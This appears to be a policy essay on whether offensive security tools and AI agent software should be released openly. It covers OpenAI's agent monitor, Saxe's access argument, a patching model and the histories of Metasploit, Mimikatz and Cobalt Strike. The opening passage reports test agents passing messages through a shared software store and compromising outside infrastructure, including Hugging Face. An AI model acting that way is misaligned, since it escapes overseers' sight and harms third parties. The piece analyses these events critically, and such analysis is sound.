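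The claim is plausible, but the test favoured the monitor. OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour, then tested it on the same incident. The version that existed in early July might have missed more. A fairer test would use incidents that the developers had not seen while improving the monitor.

An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. On 27 June a separate security tool flagged unusual network activity from an earlier run of the same kind of test. OpenAI staff traced it to agents using a shared software store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. The breach of Hugging Face began two weeks later. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

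Releasing the monitor openly would not have prevented this incident. OpenAI had the software and the people to run it, but made poor decisions about where to run it and how to respond. The incident is strong evidence that monitoring is valuable, but it does little to show that monitoring tools have to be open.

Openness would make the "more than a day" claim easier to check. Outsiders with both the monitor and the records could run the test themselves and count the monitor's false alarms on ordinary work. A monitor that interrupts every tenth harmless task would be much less useful than one that rarely does. A company can also allow outside checks by giving selected groups access, as the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour in this incident without any public release. Publishing a monitor could also help a malicious operator, who could test an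 attack against it until nothing triggers an alert.

In preliminary experiments during the investigation, OpenAI also found that its models tried to compromise outside infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the software and standing instructions it uses for its products. The technical report names the Codex software, part of which is open. A small company might therefore get some of this protection free, although the experiments do not show how much came from the software and how much from the instructions.

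Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, to investigate the attack against it. A victim can run such a model on its own machines to analyse sensitive records. The Cairn operator later used the same model for intrusions.

### Saxe's case for wide access

The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders can gain more than attackers from wide access to AI. He wrote on 1 July, before the wave of attacks with ARTEX. His argument has four main premises:

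1. There are far more defenders than attackers.
2. Defenders have far more computing power.
3. Defenders control the software under attack and can check it with AI before they release it.
4. Defenders are already losing, so they have a strong motive to adopt AI quickly, while skilled attackers can already break into any organisation with older methods.

Saxe says the outcome depends on who adopts the new capabilities, in what way and how fast.

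Most defenders protect only their own employer, so their number matters less than it seems. One intruder with many agents can try to break into hundreds of organisations, as the BOSSAI operator did. Shared software partly restores the defenders' advantage, because one fix to a popular program can protect all of its users.

Much of defenders' computing power belongs to AI and cloud companies, while the weakest systems may belong to a school or a water company. Intruders do not need to match defenders' total computing power. Most of the ARTEX installations that investigators analysed used cheap DeepSeek models, and the campaign that Amazon investigated ran on stolen access. Extra computing power also does not let defenders update a hospital device that has to stay in use.

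Early access to code is the most persuasive of the four premises, but it applies mainly to new software from companies that check it properly. Many of this year's attacks exploited weaknesses in systems already in use. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike and Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian say that the holes ARTEX exploits are not new. Defenders already know that default passwords are dangerous, so they need someone to change them rather than a better search tool.

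### Faster searches and slow repairs

Slow patching is the strongest objection to Saxe's argument, and a simple model shows why. Suppose a defender would find a flaw after D days and an attacker after A days, and the defender needs another R days to repair it and install the update. The defender finishes in time if

D + R < A

Now suppose that a free tool makes both searches s times as fast but does nothing for repairs. The condition becomes D/s + R < A/s, which is the same as

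D + sR < A

Speeding up both searches therefore has the same effect on the outcome as making repairs s times slower.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defender needs 20 days to find a flaw (D) and 30 days to repair it (R), while an attacker needs 60 days to find it (A). Without the tool, the defender finishes the repair on day 50, ten days before the attacker finds the flaw. If the tool makes both searches four times as fast, the defender finds the flaw on day 5 and finishes the repair on day 35, but the attacker finds it on day 15, so the system is open to attack for 20 days. If the defender could also cut the repair time to eight days, the repair would be finished on day 13, two days before the attacker finds the flaw.

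The result also changes if only the defender adopts the tool, because the repair is then finished on day 35 while the attacker still needs 60 days. This supports Saxe's point that the speed of adoption is decisive. It also means a release helps most when defenders get the tool first or when it speeds up repairs as well as searches.

AI can write a repair quickly (the average in DARPA's contest was 45 minutes), but R also includes the time maintainers need to review it and users need to install it. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes the company's project with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source software. In the first week, it found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects and submitted 64 proposed code changes. Many other findings were still going through disclosure, so the gap between those numbers is not a failure rate. Even so, the company says that already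 stretched maintainers have to sort real flaws from plausible false reports.

Other maintainers have become frustrated with the reports they receive. Chin and colleagues recount that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of the video software FFmpeg criticised Google for reporting valid flaws without supplying fixes. Too many reports can increase R for every flaw in the queue, including the serious ones.

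Installing a repair can take even longer. According to Cybersecurity Dive, operators of critical infrastructure often use customised equipment that makes updates hard to test, and some cannot install updates at all. An extra month of warning may make no difference to these operators.

### Defenders' motivation

Saxe's premise about motivation is the easiest to compare with evidence, which suggests that being at risk does not always make an organisation adopt new tools quickly. Theori offered to search for flaws in critical infrastructure, but had signed agreements with "fewer than five" organisations when Cybersecurity Dive interviewed one of its researchers. Some organisations did not understand how the system would work for them, some thought their own staff were enough, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits had more success with medical devices, in a partnership with the American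 health department.

The number of agreements is a narrow measure, because a company can use other AI tools or do the work itself. Infrastructure operators are also unusually cautious, often for good reason, and software companies probably adopt AI much faster. But the slow adopters include organisations whose failure would harm many people, so an average across all defenders could be misleading.

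Saxe is probably right that skilled groups could already break into most targets. But agents can still help them handle more targets at once, and several of this year's groups appear to have used agents this way. Less skilled intruders may gain even more, since they could not rely on the older methods.

Saxe notes that attackers had not transformed their operations despite years of access to AI that could write deceptive messages, and he concludes that the feared disaster had not happened. By 18 November, *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) was describing widely available tools that helped hackers breach company networks within hours and overwhelmed defenders. The events of the autumn weaken Saxe's reassurance about scale and fit better with his observation that AI mostly strengthens existing tactics.

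### From models to orchestration software

Saxe's argument is about models, and only part of it applies to orchestration software. Meyers compares the model to a car's engine, and the software around it to the body and wheels. Defenders can use a general model to review code, write repairs, read logs or answer an alert. A framework built for intrusion supports a much narrower set of tasks, and a company that runs it still has to make the repairs another way.

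Defenders' advantage in numbers matters less when the release is orchestration software, whose main purpose is to let one person direct many agents. A million defenders who each protect one company have less of an advantage over a thousand attackers if each attacker can target hundreds of companies. Defenders can automate too, but they also have to decide which changes to systems that people depend on are safe to make.

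Whether early access helps defenders depends on what the tool works with. The systems from DARPA's contest need source code, so a company that keeps its code private can use them to find flaws and help write repairs, while outsiders cannot search the code. ARTEX attacks running systems from outside, so their owners have less of a head start. The contest's systems also help attackers when the target is open-source software, because anyone can search the code and proof that a flaw exists is a useful first step towards an attack.

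Saxe's safeguards carry over less well to open orchestration code. He wants closed models to be widely available "with monitoring, abuse detection, and rapid response". The host of a model can provide these, but the developer of open code never sees how people use it. Saxe expects attackers to avoid heavy use of closed models because of such monitoring, but the intruder who breached 14 companies made heavy use of Claude and Codex.

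He also has a reason for releasing American open-weight models that hardly applies to orchestration software. He fears that much of the democratic world could depend on Chinese models whose behaviour it cannot inspect, and that those models would run commands on important servers. Orchestration code can also come from an untrusted source, but people can read it, as Café Security Research did with ARTEX.

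The balance between attackers and defenders is only part of the question for general oversight tools. A company that uses a free approval gate to stop its own agent from deleting records benefits even if no one ever attacks it, and Saxe's argument omits that benefit.

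## The record of earlier dual-use security tools

The agent frameworks that intruders misused in 2026 are too new for anyone to know their long-term effects, but older offensive security tools have a track record. They imitate attacks so that defenders can test their systems, but attackers can use them too. Developers released them in different ways. Anyone could download SATAN and Metasploit for free, one researcher published Mimikatz to prove that Windows had a flaw, and the maker of Cobalt Strike sold it only to buyers it had checked.

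### SATAN and Metasploit

Security researchers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks) in April 1995. It checked the machines on a network for a short list of well-known weaknesses, showed the results in a web browser and explained how to fix the weaknesses, but it did not break into the machines. Many people expected a wave of attacks, and Farmer lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics shortly before the release.

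The feared wave of attacks did not come, although some intruders scanned networks with SATAN. Defenders soon had free programs, such as Courtney, that warned them of a SATAN scan, but administrators were slower to fix the weaknesses in their systems. In late 1996 Farmer surveyed about 1,700 prominent internet sites and found potentially serious weaknesses in nearly two-thirds, even though administrators had been able to run the same kind of check for free for more than a year.

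Metasploit, which HD Moore released in 2003, goes further than SATAN because it can use a weakness to break in. The user picks an exploit (code that takes advantage of a particular flaw) and a payload (code to run on the machine afterwards), and the framework combines them. Before Metasploit, testers often relied on exploit code from strangers. In *The Weaponization of Pen-Testing Tools*, Winder quotes Tod Beardsley of Rapid7, which owns Metasploit, recalling that nobody knew where such code came from or whether it contained a hidden backdoor.

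Intruders also valued a reliable free tool. The Daily Swig (2020) reported that Turla, a hacking group widely linked to the Russian state, had used Metasploit for two years to gain initial access to victims' systems. If an attempt failed, Turla could withdraw and leave only traces of a program that anyone might have used.

Security companies responded by teaching their products to recognise Metasploit. Heppner, who works for the security company Sophos, argues in *How I learned to stop worrying and love 'grey hat' tools* that products also need to recognise the general methods behind such tools, because criminals soon modify the originals. In 2019, components of Metasploit or code inspired by it appeared in 73% of the incidents in which Sophos detected any tool of this kind.

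### Mimikatz

Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, found in 2011 that Windows kept users' passwords in memory in a form that a program could recover. He told Microsoft, which did not consider this a serious problem because an attacker would already need control of the machine. Delpy disagreed, because someone who controls one office computer can recover the password of an administrator who has logged in there and use it to enter many other computers. To prove this, he published Mimikatz, a program that recovers the passwords.

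Delpy at first released only the finished program and kept the source code private. According to *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a blog post from December 2019, he published the code after "clandestine services" had stolen it from him at a security conference in Russia. Delpy has described finding a stranger at his laptop in a Moscow hotel, so the theft is plausible, but who stole the code is less certain. Once someone else had it, keeping it private would have withheld it from defenders without keeping it from attackers.

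Mimikatz, which steals passwords, became one of the most widely misused security tools. NotPetya, malicious software that caused billions of dollars of damage in 2017, contained a similar component. SC Media's *What one threat group's work tells us* describes a 15-step attack in 2020 in which a group using the Ryuk ransomware still used Mimikatz for two early steps.

The evidence that a tool changed a product is also clearest for Mimikatz. Microsoft stopped keeping readable passwords in memory by default in Windows 8.1, released in 2013. The security blogger scriptjunkie, who collected arguments about such tools in 2019, credits Mimikatz with two further protections. One stops ordinary programs from reading the memory of the process that handles logins, and the other, Credential Guard, isolates login secrets from the rest of Windows.

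Microsoft introduced Credential Guard in 2015, but only in some editions of Windows, and began turning it on by default in 2022. A company that kept the default settings could therefore have waited 11 years after Mimikatz's release for the full benefit, while intruders could use the tool immediately. Microsoft might have made these changes without a public tool, but its first response to Delpy suggests that it would have taken longer.

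### Cobalt Strike

Raphael Mudge released Cobalt Strike in 2012 to let security testers imitate a skilled intruder who has already entered a network. The tester installs a small program called Beacon on a compromised machine. Beacon contacts a control server, collects commands from it and returns the results. The tester can disguise this traffic as ordinary web browsing to see whether the company's defenders notice it.

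A licence cost $3,500 a year. According to Winder, Mudge's company vetted people who asked for a trial and put identifiers in each copy to trace it. Intruders disabled the identifiers and sold or shared the altered copies, some with extra features for avoiding detection. Britain's National Crime Agency says pirated copies had been the "go-to" tool for network intrusion since the mid-2010s. On that timeline, the restrictions delayed widespread criminal use by a few years at most.

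According to Microsoft, attackers used a pirated copy of the tool against Ireland's public health service in 2021, took over more than 80% of its IT system and forced an organisation of over 100,000 people offline.

Defenders responded by writing rules to recognise Beacon's traffic and scanning the internet for control servers. Restricted sales may have slowed this work. Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) quotes a complaint that the previous owner had limited security vendors' ability to buy Cobalt Strike. A company that writes detection rules needs a copy to test them against, so refusing to sell to it may protect the tool's paying users while weakening other people's defences.

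### Litvak's search for copied code

In 2020 Paul Litvak of the Israeli start-up Intezer tried to find out which attackers used open offensive tools. He wrote in the abstract of his conference talk, *The OST map*, that people on both sides of the argument over these tools had produced little research to support their positions.

He and his colleagues made fingerprints from the code of 80 open projects. They then searched for the same patterns in thousands of malware samples that security companies had already attributed to particular groups. For another 29 tools, written as scripts, they relied on published reports of attacks.

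The Daily Swig reports that attackers of every skill level used these tools. The most widely copied were remote access tools, which let an intruder control a machine from elsewhere, and libraries for running code inside another program's memory. The least skilled groups pasted in code they barely understood and forgot to remove text that showed they had copied it. More capable criminals adapted the code, and the most capable groups built it into their own tools or used whole frameworks in subtle ways.

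Matching code is better evidence than counting mentions in reports, because investigators often overlook a small library inside a larger program. It can still miss a group that has rewritten the code thoroughly. The comparison also covers only the tools Litvak chose and the groups that security companies had identified. The matches show that attackers reused the code, but not how much time this saved them or whether they would have attacked fewer victims without it.

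Intezer's *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* adds that references to open offensive tools in reports on attackers had risen steadily since 2015. Attackers may have been using the tools more, but part of the rise may come from more reports or from better recognition of the tools.

The mapping also helped defenders. Few legitimate programs contain such libraries, so their presence is a useful warning. Intezer searched for one of them and found samples from Lazarus, a North Korean group, that almost no security product had detected. Litvak nevertheless doubted the value of publishing complete frameworks and remote access tools, because they give an intruder everything needed for the next attack. He also knew of no hard data on the benefits of open tools. Orchestration software for penetration testing is much more like those frameworks than like a small library.

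### Counts of control servers

A control server has to accept connections from the machines it controls, so researchers can often find it by scanning the internet. In its *Adversary Infrastructure Report 2020*, Recorded Future counted more than 10,000 such servers, belonging to over 80 families of tools and malware. Of these, 1,441 were for Cobalt Strike and 1,122 for Metasploit, together a quarter of the total, according to Sharma's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. Recorded Future recognised Cobalt Strike by details that operators had left unchanged, such as its standard security certificate.

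Recorded Future thought that many of the servers at large American hosting companies probably belonged to authorised testers, so these figures are not a count of attackers. The scan probably also missed some servers, since operators can escape it by changing the standard details. Recorded Future found another 393 Cobalt Strike servers by less common methods and believed it was still seeing only part of the tool's use. It also cited PwC and BlackBerry, which found that most installations whose Beacon they could examine ran pirated or trial versions. The trial versions suggest that some people may have got past the seller's checks without cracking the software.

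Newer figures come from Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), the British security company Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), and the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates security incidents. The three reports count different things.

| Source and year | What it counted | Cobalt Strike |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future, 2020 | Control servers of all tools and malware | 13.5% |
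| Recorded Future, 2025 | Control servers of offensive security tools | More than half, down from about two-thirds in 2024 |
| Bridewell, 2025 | Installations of offensive security tools | 38.4%, down from 42% in 2024 |
| Mandiant, 2025 | Malware in the break-ins it investigated | Fourth most common, after five years in first place |

The later Cobalt Strike figure, more than half, leaves out ordinary malware, so comparing it with the earlier 13.5% would overstate any growth in the tool's popularity. Metasploit's share was a little over 10% in both 2025 server counts, 22 years after its release.

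Cobalt Strike has probably declined, but it is unclear by how much. Recorded Future attributes the drop in Cobalt Strike's share partly to a slight fall in detections and partly to the larger number of tools it now tracks. Bridewell reports a fall of at least 34%, from over 6,000 servers in 2024 to 3,944 in 2025. But in the same report, Bridewell counts more than 6,000 separate internet addresses for Cobalt Strike in 2025. The 2024 total seems to be a count of addresses too, and if so, the number may have hardly fallen.

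Mandiant's figure is the best evidence that misuse has fallen, since every case in it is a real break-in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that Beacon once appeared in more than a quarter of Mandiant's investigations. But Mandiant's clients are not typical victims, and attackers still use Beacon. In its report on the first half of 2026, Recorded Future (2026) lists Beacon among the malware it most often associates with the stage after a break-in.

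Agent frameworks cannot explain much of the decline in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) does not describe 2025 as a year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Many intruders seem to have moved to other conventional tools. Bridewell found that the share held by Sliver, a free open-source alternative, rose from about 15% to 23.2%.

### Popularity and cause

Cisco's Talos researchers found Cobalt Strike in 66% of the ransomware attacks they responded to in the summer of 2020, according to Winder. That figure doesn't measure how many of the attacks would have happened without it.

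Suppose a tool appears in a share p of attacks, and that a fraction q of those attacks would have gone ahead with something else. The share that depended on the tool is then

p × (1 − q)

The Talos figure gives p, the share of attacks that used the tool, as 66%. The share that needed it depends on q, the fraction of those attacks that could have been carried out without it. If q is one half, the tool was necessary for 33% of all attacks, but if q is nine-tenths, it was necessary for only 6.6%. Nobody has measured q, and it can't be calculated from server counts.

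The Ryuk attack suggests that q could be high for a single tool. The intruders used Mimikatz to steal passwords and later ran LaZagne, another free password-recovery program. They also used ordinary administration software that companies install for their own staff. Without Mimikatz, they would probably have relied more on these alternatives, although they might not have recovered the same passwords.

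A tool can also be popular for reasons that have little to do with what it makes possible. Intruders choose Cobalt Strike partly because so many testers use it that a defender who notices it may assume an authorised test is under way. Heppner likewise often could not tell internal audits from attacks in the Sophos figures.

A worse tool might have made some attacks slower or smaller without preventing them, so even an accurate q would miss some of the harm. Comparing attacks before and after a tool's release might capture it. For Mimikatz, researchers would need to know how often intruders stole passwords from Windows memory before 2011. Few companies could have recognised the technique then, so the records probably do not exist.

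### The dispute of 2019

In late 2019, security researchers argued publicly about whether people should keep publishing dual-use security tools. Caudill (2020), in *Utilitarian Nightmare*, reduced the issue to whether it is ethical to release tools that let attackers exploit weaknesses they otherwise could not.

Andrew Thompson, who worked for Mandiant and its parent company FireEye, started much of the argument with a blog post. He accepted that offensive tools help security. As SC Media quotes him, "Their unrestricted availability is a problem", since attackers get a free supply of capabilities that may be enough to run a whole operation. His case has roughly four steps:

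1. Attackers use tools that researchers publish without restriction.
2. Without those tools, they would have to spend money and time developing their own.
3. Their resources are limited, so this would reduce the number or quality of their attacks.
4. Defenders could keep most of the benefits if only suitable people had access.

Litvak's matches, Turla's use of Metasploit and the Ryuk attack leave little doubt about the first step, that both state groups and criminals use published tools.

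Critics mostly attacked the second and third steps by arguing that attackers would develop their own tools anyway. In *Adding to the Dialogue*, the blogger daniel-infosec, who sided with Thompson, considered this the most valid objection but replied that attackers would then have to pay for the work. That is a good reply, particularly for criminals, who Litvak thought had a strong motive to use free tools because they have less money than state groups. But withholding one tool can add little to attackers' expenses when others remain available, as the growth of Sliver suggests. Thompson's argument therefore holds only if restrictions cover many tools at once.

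The fourth step is weaker. Cobalt Strike's maker restricted its sales, yet it became the most common offensive tool in the server counts. *Misconceptions* made this objection in 2019 and added the example of the Shadow Brokers, a group that obtained secret hacking tools from the US National Security Agency and published them. Other vetted tools have leaked since. Recorded Future reports that criminals have circulated copies of Brute Ratel, a commercial rival to Cobalt Strike.

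Restriction can still limit misuse after a tool leaks. Brute Ratel accounted for 3.1% of the installations in Bridewell's count, while Sliver accounted for 23.2%. The gap is consistent with restriction deterring some users, though many things besides price and access could explain it. A pirated copy may also be an old version, which leaves its users without later improvements unless they can add their own, as some Cobalt Strike users did.

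*Misconceptions* is less convincing when it claims that the Shadow Brokers' leak and the patches helped careful organisations prevent attacks such as WannaCry, a worm that damaged computers around the world in May 2017. WannaCry used one of the leaked exploits. Microsoft had released the patch in March, a month before the group published that exploit, so organisations that installed it promptly did not need the leak to protect them.

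### Untested defenders

The other main reply to Thompson was that defenders who never face realistic attacks cannot know whether their protection works. Miessler, in *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, recalls the argument that testers need these tools to persuade a company's defenders to take a threat seriously. Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* similarly argues that a successful authorised attack disproves a company's claim that its product is secure.

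Mimikatz supports this reply well. Delpy's private report did not persuade Microsoft, but the company changed Windows after he made the attack easy for anyone to reproduce. Mimikatz is a stronger example than Metasploit because it demonstrated a specific flaw that Microsoft could fix for everyone. Metasploit collects hundreds of known exploits, so it mostly shows that some customers have not installed existing patches.

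Defenders could also test themselves with restricted tools, as Cobalt Strike's customers did. Restriction excludes people who cannot afford the licence or pass the checks, and how much this hurts defence depends on how many of them would have used the tool well. *Misconceptions* argues that limits on access hurt the weakest organisations most. But daniel-infosec replies that the vast majority of companies can barely manage basic security and could not respond quickly to a new tool. A comment on Venture in Security says that offensive tools help only the "security one percent", the few organisations with the staff to learn from them.

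These last two claims are based on industry experience, not a survey, and they leave out an indirect benefit. A small company gains when Microsoft changes Windows or antivirus vendors start detecting Beacon, as with the repairs to SQLite. It gains much less from a tool that exposes poor settings, because its own staff would have to correct them.

*Misconceptions* applies a formula from criminology, in which a threat requires capability, opportunity and motive. Published tools increase attackers' capability, but defenders can use the same tools to find and remove opportunities. Thompson's opponents are right that both effects exist. The formula does not show which is larger, and Farmer's 1996 survey is a reason not to assume that people fix a weakness once a free tool can find it.

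Winder concludes that the benefits of penetration-testing tools will always outweigh the harm from misuse. Neither side has evidence for a claim that strong. As with ARTEX, nearly all the available measurements are of misuse, so the harm is easier to see but not necessarily greater than the benefits.

The two sides also discussed partial restrictions. According to daniel-infosec, Thompson had in mind a spectrum of tools, only some of which might need restricting. The blogger suggested licensing testers and compared this to medicine, where some drugs require a prescription and others don't. He admitted that licensing would keep some people out of the profession but thought that was acceptable. Such rules would probably work better for new tools, since nobody can take back the copies of Metasploit already in circulation.

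### Action against pirated copies

In April 2023 Microsoft, Fortra (which now owns Cobalt Strike) and Health-ISAC (an American group through which health organisations share warnings) began a campaign against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike. According to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023), the company had previously disrupted the control servers of particular malware families, but this time it worked with Fortra to remove illegal copies of a legitimate product.

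A US court order, based partly on copyright, allowed the partners to disrupt the infrastructure behind these pirated copies of Cobalt Strike. They could claim copyright infringement because Cobalt Strike is proprietary. An intruder who breaks into a hospital with Metasploit commits a crime, but ordinarily does not infringe Metasploit's licence by running it. Restricted sales did not keep Cobalt Strike from criminals, but they left its owner with a legal claim against anyone running a pirated copy.

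In the last week of June 2024, the National Crime Agency led a police operation with forces from six other countries, and Europol coordinated the international work. They identified 690 addresses with malicious copies at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 of the addresses (86%) were offline by the end of the week. Private companies contributed almost 1.2 million technical traces that defenders could look for.

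The operation may have caused only a short interruption. Recorded Future's 2020 study found that control servers lasted about 55 days on average. If the intruders behind the 690 servers replaced them at that rate, they were setting up nearly 13 a day and would have had 593 new ones within seven weeks. This is a rough estimate, because the 55-day average covers all kinds of malware. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) also found that police action against malicious infrastructure often had only a temporary effect.

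Continuous removal should work better than a single raid. Fortra's *Update stopping cybercriminals from abusing Cobalt Strike*, published around the campaign's second anniversary, says the partners had seized more than 200 domains. They were also taking copies down faster, on average less than a week after detection for American servers and less than two weeks worldwide. If the partners detect servers early, intruders have much less than 55 days to use each one.

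Fortra's main result is that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" fell by 80% in two years, but it does not explain how it counted them. A reduction of that size should be visible in other counts. For example, if 600 of 1,000 servers ran unauthorised copies at the start, and 80% of those disappeared while the licensed copies stayed, 520 servers would remain, a fall of 48%.

The outside counts neither confirm nor contradict Fortra's claim. They do not separate pirated copies from licensed ones, and the slight decline that Recorded Future noted was from 2024 to 2025, by which time most of the reduction may already have happened. Mandiant's finding that Beacon became less common in real break-ins fits the claim. But intruders may also have learned to hide their copies, which would reduce the number Fortra could observe but not the number in use.

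Even a real fall of 80% would not mean 80% fewer victims. Some intruders may have given up or worked more slowly, while others could switch to Sliver, which is free. Bridewell saw this kind of replacement among password-stealing programs, where use of one often grew after police acted against another. The campaign probably made intrusion with Cobalt Strike more expensive, but its results don't measure the effect on intrusion as a whole.

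### Differences from agent software

AI researchers have borrowed ideas from computer security before, including in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* examines that borrowing and proposes a more structured way to compare the two fields. Comparing agent software with older security tools also needs some care, because it differs from them in several ways that affect the likely harm.

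Earlier tools left most decisions to a person. Someone using Cobalt Strike had to interpret what Beacon returned from each machine and choose the next command. An agent does much of this itself, as it did for hours at a time in the Cairn attacks.

Earlier security tools had already reduced the skill an intruder needed, so agents differ from them in this respect only by degree. The National Crime Agency says that criminals needed little expertise or money to use pirated Cobalt Strike, partly because the legal version came with training guides and videos. Litvak's least skilled groups copied code without understanding it. These tools did less to reduce the attention each victim required, so a ransomware gang usually needed more people to attack more victims. Agents may remove much of that limit, in which case an older tool's modest effect on the number of attacks could be a poor guide to the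 effect of tools for agents.

Agent software also improves whenever its operator connects a better model, whereas Metasploit gains a new ability only when someone writes a module for it. A first year with little misuse was good evidence about SATAN, because the program would do the same thing the next year, but it would be much weaker evidence about an agent framework.

The same difference affects defenders. Microsoft could study how Mimikatz obtained passwords and block that method. But an agent that finds one method blocked can try another, and many of this year's attacks relied on default passwords and exposed services, which no single patch can fix. Recognising copied code may also become less useful when the model writes new commands for each victim. For now, agents still call many of the old tools, which defenders can still recognise.

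When an agent relies on a hosted model, the host can see and refuse the agent's requests. This gives defenders an advantage they lacked with Cobalt Strike, whose maker could not see what an intruder typed into a pirated copy.

The older tools also had a narrower purpose than most orchestration software, and their lawful users were mainly people who tested or studied security. The comparison therefore fits ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI much better than LangGraph, which companies also use for customer service, research and office work. Restricting LangGraph would burden all of those users, and the 2019 dispute is little help in estimating how much.

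## What the disclosure debate says about releasing tools

Defenders of open attack tools often borrow arguments from an older dispute over whom to tell about a newly discovered software flaw, how much to say and when. Most security researchers now accept norms under which flaws are eventually published. Those norms support releasing a tool openly only if publishing the tool leads to repairs, as publishing a flaw does.

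### Secrecy, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

Under secrecy, someone who finds a software flaw tells no one, or only the software's maker, and the details stay private. The main argument for secrecy is that many attackers would never find the flaw by themselves, but a public description shows them where to look. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) also cites the researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued that finding flaws improves software too little to justify the drawbacks of disclosing them.

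Full disclosure means publishing all the details of a flaw immediately, sometimes with working attack code, whether or not a fix exists. Its supporters say that makers neglect flaws their customers don't know about, and that users who know about a flaw can at least switch off the affected feature.

Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker about a flaw first and publishing it after a fix or a deadline. The delay gives the maker time to fix the flaw, and the deadline keeps some of the pressure that full disclosure creates. Arora and colleagues summarise an earlier mathematical analysis in which neither secrecy nor instant disclosure is best for society, and a well-chosen deadline can make companies deliver patches sooner.

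The case for eventually publishing a flaw depends on several steps. The finder describes a specific flaw that a known maker can repair. Publication, or the threat of it, gives the maker a reason to hurry, because customers complain and investors may sell. The maker then issues a fix, and users install it. If any step fails, publication may help attackers more than anyone else.

### Studies of patches and attacks

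There is good evidence that disclosing flaws pushes makers to release patches earlier. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and two co-authors studied flaws recorded by CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates disclosure, and by the SecurityFocus database. In the 2010 version of their paper, they estimated that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

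The effect on attackers is harder to measure. In their 2006 study, Arora and colleagues model an attacker who can launch up to k attacks and goes ahead if

k[ρn(1 − θ) − c] > C₀

Here n is the share of machines with the flaw, θ is the share of those that have been patched, and ρ is the gain from each successful attack. Each attempt costs c, and C₀ is the cost of obtaining working attack code. Publication lowers C₀. A patch raises θ as users install it, but it can also lower C₀, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. In this model, a patch could therefore either increase or reduce attacks.

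To find out, Arora and colleagues used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users. They recorded the traffic in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, and searched it for attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws. Only 44 of the flaws attracted any. The results depended on the method:

| Method | Effect of publishing a secret flaw | Effect of patching a published flaw |
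|---|---|---|
| Comparing changes in average attacks | 0.74 more attacks a day | 0.48 fewer attacks a day |
| Regression allowing for lasting differences between flaws | 0.11 more attacks a day | 0.17 more attacks a day |

A third analysis also accounted for the time since publication and since the patch. In that analysis, patching a known flaw reduced attacks, while patching a previously unknown one caused a spike. The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The analysis implies about 31 fewer attacks a day on each machine after a patch, but the average flaw attracted less than one attack a day whether secret, published or patched.

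The study also shows how much attackers can learn from a patch. On average, the first attack came 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but only 16 days after the maker published the flaw and a patch together.

In a 2011 paper, Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra studied real companies instead, using security alerts from 960 clients of an American security provider. When finders disclosed a flaw immediately, attacks began sooner and affected slightly more of the companies, but there were slightly fewer attacks in total. This doesn't necessarily contradict the honeypot study, in which Arora and colleagues found more attacks after publication. Arora and colleagues compared flaws before and after publication, while Ransbotham and Mitra compared two ways of disclosing them. Companies can also respond to a warning, whereas a honeypot stays vulnerable.

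Publishing attack code goes further than describing a flaw. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) examined 75,807 flaws over six years and found public attack code for 3,164 of them, about 4%. The median time to publication was two days, but some code came out much later, which raised the mean to 91 days.

Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) covers 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. When attack code came out before the patch, attackers gained an average 47-day advantage over defenders, and companies did not fix the flaw any more urgently. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction v7* compares how quickly several hundred organisations fixed flaws with how attacks spread from the first organisation to the last. When the patch came first, defenders were ahead most of the time. Kenna sells software for managing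 flaws and commissioned the research, although *Prioritization to Prediction v6* states that the Cyentia Institute analysed Kenna's data independently.

Kenna's result on urgency is consistent with the finding that disclosure speeds up patches, because disclosure can make a software maker write a patch sooner without making its customers install it any sooner. Part of the 47 days is also unavoidable, since no company can install a patch that does not exist yet. Attackers may also write code early for the flaws most useful to them, in which case attacks on those flaws would have spread quickly anyway. It is also uncommon for code to come out before a patch. Bellis writes in *How security teams can prevent a 47-day patching handicap* that makers patch the vast majority of flaws before the public record of them appears.

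Together, the studies support publishing a flaw once a patch exists. They offer much less support for publishing attack code first in the hope that users will take the flaw seriously.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's argument

OpenAI called its delayed release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics used the same vocabulary. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of the model to show that withholding it was futile. One of them pointed out that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month.

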